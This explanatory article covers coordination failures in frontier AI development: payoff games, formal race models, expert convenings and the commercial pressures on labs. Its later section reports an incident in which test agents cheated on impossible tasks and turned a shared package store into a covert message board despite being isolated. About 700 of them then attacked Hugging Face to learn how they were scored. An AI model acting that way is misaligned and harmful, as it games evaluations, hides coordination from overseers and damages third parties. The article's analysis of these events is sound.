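# Coordination failures in AI development and how expert convenings try to address them

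## What a coordination failure is, who must coordinate and what expert convenings do

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. In AI development, people worry about a race in which frontier developers, the companies and state projects building the most capable AI models of their time, may move faster and spend less on safety than they would like because each expects its rivals to do the same. The alternative is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Since at least 2017, researchers, officials and company staff have been meeting to work out how developers could do this. These expert convenings bring together specialists from several fields to produce a shared analysis, statement or plan. They range from closed workshops to international summits, and hardly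 any of them can order a developer to do anything.

Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that by late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no lab was in a position to slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for pacing AI development, and the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support. These people are describing a coordination failure, though they could be mistaken or bluffing.

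### Races that are not coordination failures

Some developers race because they underestimate the danger. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that a company can fail to foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety, and so unintentionally let the other developers down. Better evidence can fix this problem because it comes from ignorance.

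Other developers race because they prefer racing. A company that expects to win, and thinks the prize is worth the risk, loses something by slowing down, and trusting its rivals more will not change its mind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states and find conditions under which this happens. The leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the lagging state races because it sees a small window of opportunity to overtake. A joint pause would leave the lagging state worse off by its own judgment, so the two have a conflict of interest rather than a missed deal that both wanted. Somebody has to compensate the lagging state, force it to pause or accept that it will race.

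Whose preferences count also matters. A price war is a coordination failure among the companies fighting it, but it benefits their customers. Askell and colleagues worry about AI races for the narrower reason that competition could push safety below both the level the public wants and the level the companies themselves want.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses "coordination problem" only for cases where interests mostly align, such as agreeing on a common AI platform, and classifies AI races as competition. The broader definition covers both kinds of case. They do differ, but a small change to one payoff is enough to turn one into the other.

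### Two small games

Suppose developers A and B each choose to pace or to race without first seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are A's payoffs on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. B's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| A's choice | B's choice | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 4 | 4 |
| Pace | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Pace | 3 | 5 |
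| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what B does. If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is better when 4p > p + 2, that is, when p is more than two-thirds.

Two-thirds is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor. If A thinks B is equally likely to pace or race, pacing is worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so A races. The game's name comes from a passage in Rousseau, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) turns into a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together, though either can slip off and catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.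 Either both pace or both race. Everyone prefers the first, but racing is the better bet for a player who can't predict what the other will do, so game theorists call it "risk-dominant".

If the payoff for racing against a pacer rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so p no longer matters, and A would race even if it were certain that B would pace. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when each could have had 4.

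A failed stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside, because in both, two developers are racing and unhappy about it, but the remedies differ. In a stag hunt, each developer needs assurance, meaning a good reason to believe that the other will pace its development. The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that once both sides have that assurance, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, because neither gains by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help, because each developer gains by racing even when it is sure the other will not.

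There, something has to change the payoffs, such as a regulator fining any developer that races. A fine of 1.5 cuts the racing payoffs from 5 and 2 to 3.5 and 0.5, which turns the game into a stag hunt in which A should pace if p is above one half. A fine of more than 2 makes pacing the better choice whatever B does. This assumes that the regulator catches every racer. If it catches only half, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which lets each party check whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which reduces the payoff from cheating.

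Repetition can also change the payoffs. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. A player who defects risks retaliation in the next round, and Askell and colleagues note that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt. They add that if AI progress is extremely rapid, the race may be closer to a single round, which would weaken the deterrent.

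The same paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that the other side will cooperate, and a favourable change in any of the four payoffs. In the stag hunt above, just one payoff change is enough to lower the confidence A needs from two-thirds to one half. The payoff for mutual pacing could rise to 5, the payoff for pacing alone could rise to 1, the payoff for racing against a pacer could fall to 2, or the payoff for mutual racing could fall to 1.

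### Which game are developers playing?

Axios calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and so do many people who argue for racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds an equilibrium of mutual sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree. On the view they attribute to advocates of racing, each side gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 0 if it holds back alone and 2 if both race. They argue that a race raises catastrophic risks even for its winner, that the winner may not gain lasting dominance, and that cooperation has benefits of its own. Their revised figures, in the same order, are 5, 3, 0 and 1, which make the game a stag hunt. They warn that only the ordering of the figures should be given weight. Their conclusion therefore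 depends on whether a solo win ranks above or below a joint slowdown, which is what the two camps dispute.

The LessWrong post calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to become a stag hunt. It sets the payoff at zero if nobody builds superintelligence. A lone racer wins a prize W if its system turns out to be controllable and suffers a disaster D if it does not. Racing alone therefore beats mutual restraint only while the probability of disaster is below W/(W + |D|). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. One commenter raised the good objection that, for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which makes W very large for that person. The author replied that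 government leaders don't think about it that way, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

So the answer depends on what a small number of executives and officials think, and it can differ from one to the next. There may also be more than one answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's formal race model, racing and pacing are both stable at intermediate levels of risk. Askell and colleagues observe that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is true of only some adjustments. Enforcement is therefore safer to plan for when it is unclear which game applies, provided someone can supply it.

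### Who has to coordinate

Real races have more than two players, and the players control different things.

Companies decide how fast to train models, how much to spend on safety, when to release and what to disclose. Their internal models can be well ahead of their public ones, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this concealment makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Investors control the money and have a large financial stake in speed. According to Axios, shares tied to AI make up roughly 40% of the stock market and a record one-third of American wealth.

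States control law, export licences, public money and the power to sign treaties, but they are not fully independent of the companies. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on theories of international political economy to argue that governments often have reason to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the absence of any global authority above states among the barriers to restraint. This is a problem if the game between states is a prisoner's dilemma, since that is the game that needs an enforcer. Militaries buy AI systems and also hold the crudest means of enforcement, which is to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres.

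Researchers control their own labour and reputations. Reis even counts some AI workers as geopolitical actors, and the July petition lends weight to this idea. The public controls votes and purchases. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. As customers, though, people have little leverage over safety. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect aviation software.

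These groups are hard to separate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on exercises in which people play out AI futures, describes races between companies, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. Two American companies might agree to end their own race, only for their government to urge them to race China. China is not a single player either. The white paper from a 2018 Foresight Institute workshop, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence*, criticizes American commentary for tending to treat the country as a single closed entity with a single AI drive, when it has many agencies with different agendas. An offer designed for China as a whole may appeal to none of them.

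### What a meeting without authority can supply

Expert convenings come in several kinds. A closed workshop brings invited specialists together, often to map a problem before anyone has a plan for it. A scenario exercise has participants play through a crisis in assigned roles, such as a company head or a government minister. A Track 2 dialogue is a set of unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, held outside government negotiations so that participants can suggest ideas without committing their governments to them. A scientific assessment has a panel review the research and report what the evidence supports and where experts disagree. A summit brings governments and companies together in public and often produces voluntary commitments that no law enforces.

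Many of the private meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that adopted it in 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*. Participants may use what they hear, but in Chatham House's words, they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", or of any other participant. The rule is meant to let people speak candidly. For example, an employee of an AI company can say that her employer would slow down if its rivals did, and participants from those rivals can consider this afterwards. But they cannot attribute the statement to her or her company, so they cannot hold the company to it.

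The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, used the Rule in July 2023 for the first meeting of its Expert Group on AI Futures. The group had 54 members from at least 21 countries, and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended alongside officials from Britain, Germany and the European Commission. The published notes list the participants but do not attribute opinions to them. A strict reading of the Rule would not allow even the list, so the participants presumably agreed to be named.

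A meeting like this can give participants information about the technology and about what the other people in the room believe. It can show two developers who thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma that they are in a stag hunt. It can also show that nobody knows what to do. The computer scientist David Duvenaud helped convene a workshop in July 2025 on life after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking). He hoped it would make more people see that there was "basically no plan", but he told the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, which supported the event, that he feared outsiders might instead conclude that experts were calmly handling things.

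Common language is probably an important benefit of expert convenings. If A and B have never agreed on what counts as pacing, each can believe that it is keeping its word while the other cheats. Duettmann and colleagues give an example from their workshop: a Western participant may take "good AI" to mean AI that respects human rights, and a Chinese participant may well not. Members of the OECD group disagreed over open-source models and over how much attention to give artificial general intelligence. They recorded these disagreements and agreed not to force a consensus.

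Duettmann and colleagues also credit such meetings with building trust, which in the stag hunt means raising p. But the trust grows between the people who attend, and A's decision to race may be made by a chief executive or a board that has never met anyone from B.

Finally, a meeting can produce draft terms, such as definitions, thresholds, inspection procedures, and wording for a law or treaty. Draft terms are the only product of a meeting that bears directly on a prisoner's dilemma, because participants cannot impose a fine but can draft one. The OECD group planned to work this way, first taking stock of risks, then developing scenarios, and then making recommendations that governments would review but could ignore.

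## Models of how a race lowers safety

A payoff table takes the payoffs for pacing and racing as given, while formal race models derive them from factors such as how far apart the racers are, how much luck matters and how much each would mind losing. These models are useful for finding which assumptions a conclusion depends on. For example, the claim that racers are safer when they know less about each other holds in one well-known model but fails in other, similar models. The models can't be used to estimate how likely an AI disaster is, because the modeller has to supply most of the numbers.

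### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

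The range of skill among teams, μ, determines how much skill affects who wins. If μ is 10, abandoning all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score and seldom changes the winner. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

In the model, a team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. The term e is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

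Suppose two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and both start at s = 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by 0.01, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and its rival does the same for the same reason. They stop cutting at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. In general, a small cut benefits a team as long as s × e/μ is above one half, so two teams settle at s = μ/(2e), or at full safety if μ/(2e) is more than 1.

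At s = 0.5, each team has a half chance of winning and the AI has a half chance of working, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would expect 0.5. Neither team can fix this coordination failure alone, because a team that moves to full safety while its rival stays at 0.5 wins one race in eight and expects 0.125. If the rival committed to full safety, the team would be tempted to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting its own safety to about 0.82 would raise its expected payoff to 0.54, the most it could get.

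In this example, halving the enmity to 0.5 removes the danger because both teams then choose full safety. The paper suggests teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

Adding teams lowers safety. With n teams the safety level is μ/(en), so five teams in the original example choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance of disaster. A small cut in safety gives each team the same extra chance of winning as before, but each team starts with only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

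### What racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams, a team with capability c at enmity e chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e) in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2, and a team with capability 1 chooses only 0.5. Weak teams cut safety the most because caution would leave them with almost no chance of winning. The cuts don't help them, because the most capable team still wins every time, but with a more dangerous AI.

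Next, every team learns every team's capability. The leader's safety level now depends only on its margin over the second team, and equals that margin divided by the enmity, e. Suppose e is 0.5 and the two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The margin is 0.2, so the leader chooses s = 0.4 and scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. To beat that, the laggard would have to set its safety below 0.2, where winning is worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, because the leader succeeds with probability 0.4 and the laggard values that success at 0.5. The laggard therefore has no reason to cut safety in order to win, but the leader has accepted a 60% chance of disaster to remove that incentive. At this level of enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.5 or more could be completely safe.

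The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on μ, the importance of skill. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

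This result is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open about their progress, but it depends on there being no luck in the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up for two states but gives the weaker one some chance of winning. That chance depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 62% at m = 5 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model.

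Risk generally rises with decisiveness (m), because cutting corners is more tempting when it reliably wins the race. Decisiveness also affects whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous above it. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Once luck plays a part, a small cut in safety no longer decides a close race, so both sides quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes largely from states that know they are weak, and these states change their behaviour much more slowly as luck begins to matter.

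Openness can also add almost no risk when a race is very decisive. At those same values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both public and private knowledge. The gap widens when capabilities vary more. At μ = 2, the risk is 38% under public knowledge and 30% under private knowledge.

Nobody has a good way to measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving on something that already does. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 American and British officials were much more certain, and the United States went on to test a bomb despite Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. Making an AI model bigger looks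 more like improving on something that already works, which suggests that m is worryingly high.

In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Safety falls further in that version because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the protection.

The biggest limitation is that the racers choose once and never respond to each other. When firms can retaliate, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, concealment makes pacing harder. So information can hurt when racers use it to decide how much to skimp on safety, but it can help when they use it to enforce a deal.

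### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which teams copy whichever strategy has been successful. The three strategies are to always develop safely, to never do so, and to start safely and then copy the rival's last move. Unsafe teams work s times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability q of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

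In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe teams share the prize, as do two unsafe teams. The unsafe teams reach it s times as fast, but each loses its share with probability q. Safety is therefore better for the pair when s(1 − q) < 1, or q > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. For safety to spread by imitation, its average payoff against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals must be higher than that of unsafe development. This requires the risk q to exceed 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 78%, and above it teams become safe without a regulator. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe but drift into unsafe development, so regulation helps. Below 33%, forcing them to be safe makes them worse off.

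That last conclusion depends only on the teams' payoffs, because the model defines social welfare as their average payoff. When q is 30%, two unsafe teams expect 1.05 times as much as two safe ones, so the model treats a 30% chance of losing everything as acceptable for a 5% higher expected payoff. That may be fair to the teams, but the calculation leaves out people outside the race. If a setback could hurt them too, regulation would be worth having at a lower level of risk.

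Adding teams to a short race widens the range of conditions in which regulation helps, because one unsafe team can beat a group of safe ones. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, teams may instead be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and closer monitoring makes this worse.

Researchers have also started running races like this with human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and a company that has played unsafely may lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This fits the behaviour of the weak teams in the 2013 model, though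 players in a short game are in a very different position from a company's board.

Being behind does not always make a racer reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if a laggard's rivals are only moderately hostile, or if it is not very capable, it avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the race between companies. In its model, three labs each decide how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

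Gan models how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the loss from waiting. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the required reduction triples to 0.75 points. Delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The lab therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs following the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

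These figures are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. Under the common rule, the labs nearly stop capability research, spending 0.06% of their computing power on it. If the rule can add no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. Gan attributes 91% or 39% of the extra risk to the contest, and the rest to each lab ignoring the danger to the others, depending on which of the two he removes first.

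The comparisons within the model are more useful. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. When Gan requires every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs respond by putting more into capability research. A lab that slows down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule does, because its rivals slow down only partially.

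In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Openness here means sharing the discoveries themselves, whereas in the earlier models it means knowing how capable a rival is. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### Conditions for cooperation

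Askell and colleagues give names to their five conditions for cooperation, and each corresponds to something in the race models.

| Condition | Meaning | Where it appears in the models |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the other to cooperate | Which outcome firms expect when racing and pacing are both stable |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth a lot | The speed of safety research, which sets how fast firms can advance while pacing |
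| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Enmity, which sets how bad it is to lose |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains little | Decisiveness, and the extra speed of unsafe teams |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is bad for everyone | The chance of a setback or disaster |

The conditions for cooperation affect one another. A company that trusts its rival more also expects more from cooperating, and trust can build or collapse in a cycle. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is harder when two front-runners are close together, because each gains more by not cooperating. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the 2013 model's terms, such a promise lowers enmity.

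"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" suggests four ways to make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: correcting misconceptions, working together on shared research problems, opening up to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. A meeting of experts can start on the first two without anyone's permission. The decisiveness of the race is harder to influence, since it depends largely on the technology.

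### Customers, finish lines and unlike racers

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down, but safety can also attract customers, which offsets some of the disadvantage. Suppose that, in the first two-team example, better sales offset half of what a team loses in the race by being careful. A small cut in safety then raises its chance of winning by only half as much, and both teams choose full safety.

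Askell and colleagues think customers' demand for safe products, together with liability and regulation, is the most plausible reason that drug companies don't cut safety to beat each other to market, even though being first is valuable to them too. They doubt that it works as well for AI. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. Customers' preference for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass them gives its developer little reason to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone equally. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI, because later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes.

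Another objection is that the AI race may have no finish line, and companies might keep trying to stay ahead of each other, as they do in other industries. Askell and colleagues say the pressure remains as long as several companies are close and benefit from being ahead. It should ease if one of them gets far ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line either. Two firms earn more as their own capability grows and less as their rival's does. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. In one example, racing is the only stable outcome when the effective disaster rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing can each be stable. Above 1, pacing is stable and racing is not.

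In one worked case, at 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The firm gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to rule out unilateral restraint, even though both firms would be better off pacing together. Removing the finish line makes permanent restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A more serious problem is that the racers in these models are so alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, though it notes that the real race may involve private companies and smaller states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.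 The 2013 model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, but a team that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to hold back, and its more careful rivals have to account for its behaviour.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of an AI race as a risk alongside the race itself. Judging by the models, such talk could lower safety by persuading developers that the winner takes everything, which makes the race seem decisive, and that a rival's victory would be a calamity, which raises enmity. This could happen even if the claims are false, because developers act on what they believe.

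Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He presumably hoped that the Americans would give up. But the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

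Some people who talk about an AI race today have a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen does the same. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning. *Against the new space race* similarly objects that comparing AI to the space race presents technology as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, and presses governments to regulate less.

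Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so an advocate of racing can't treat the opponent's speed as fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

The word "race" is only part of the problem. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* itself says that the rhetoric reflects real changes, including companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead the world in AI. If developers are already racing, calling it something else won't make any of them more confident that the others will slow down.

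In several of these models, how safely a racer acts depends on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is, so judging the racers' positions more carefully might help. Public rankings are a poor guide to who is ahead. Chatham House (2023) points out that some indexes rank countries by their number of "AI players", which can count a leading research university the same as a small start-up. A government that concludes from such a ranking that it is falling behind may neglect safety to close a gap that doesn't exist.

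## Why companies that see the danger keep competing

The 2013 race model assumes that developers know how dangerous their choices are and race anyway. Some people at the leading AI companies describe their position in much the same way. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI models do what people intend. He puts the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). In the same article, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. Both men were still working at their companies, which were still building more powerful models.

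Companies that warn about the dangers of AI while competing to build it could be insincere. But a sincere leader could also keep competing, because a company that stops alone loses a lot and may not make anyone safer.

### The price of stopping alone

A company that holds back a model loses sales to any rival with a comparable one. That leaves it less money for the enormous amount of computing power needed to train its next model.

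Investors add to the pressure. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a $30 trillion potential market. People who buy shares on that basis are paying for growth, so announcing a slowdown just before the sale would probably lower the share price.

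Researchers can also leave for rivals, and Karpf mentions offers of eight- or nine-figure pay for top engineers. A company that falls behind has less money to match such offers and can no longer promise recruits the chance to work on the best models. Employees who own shares also have a personal reason to want their company to grow.

Companies also fear that a less responsible competitor will take the lead. In June, Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

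The argument that a company would make matters worse by dropping out depends on how much its exit would raise the risk from the others. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three companies each carry an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 14.3%. If one drops out and the others carry on as before, the combined risk falls to 9.75%. Its exit would increase the combined risk only if it raised the risk from each remaining company above about 7.4%, perhaps because they lost a source of safety research or a competitor that embarrassed them into taking precautions.

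A smaller rise in rivals' risk is enough to make a careful company's departure harmful. If the company's own risk is only 2%, its departure does harm once each rival's risk goes from 5% to about 6%. Any company that considers itself the safest will therefore find the argument persuasive. The argument may still be wrong, because in Gan's model rivals respond to one lab's slowdown by slowing down a little themselves.

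### From the Hugging Face incident to a resignation

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) try to break into software through a specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found that a shared store of software packages revealed what other agents were doing, and they began using it as a message board.

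According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for their method. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

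Two staff members and a contractor from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions are about what the agents did and don't address whether competition had made OpenAI careless.

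Anthropic disclosed its own incidents within about a week of OpenAI's announcement. Fortune reported that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

The employees' petition for an international slowdown framework followed on 28 July. Senior executives were among those who signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The petition did not commit anyone to slowing down, but it suggests that people near the top of these companies wanted the option.

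On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

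Coxon's account is evidence of what people in the companies believe, not of misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about the future because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped them justify pushing ahead. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

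### The essay of 12 September

Four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei wrote that it had been making AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

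Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted every frontier developer to behave as though the incident had happened to it.

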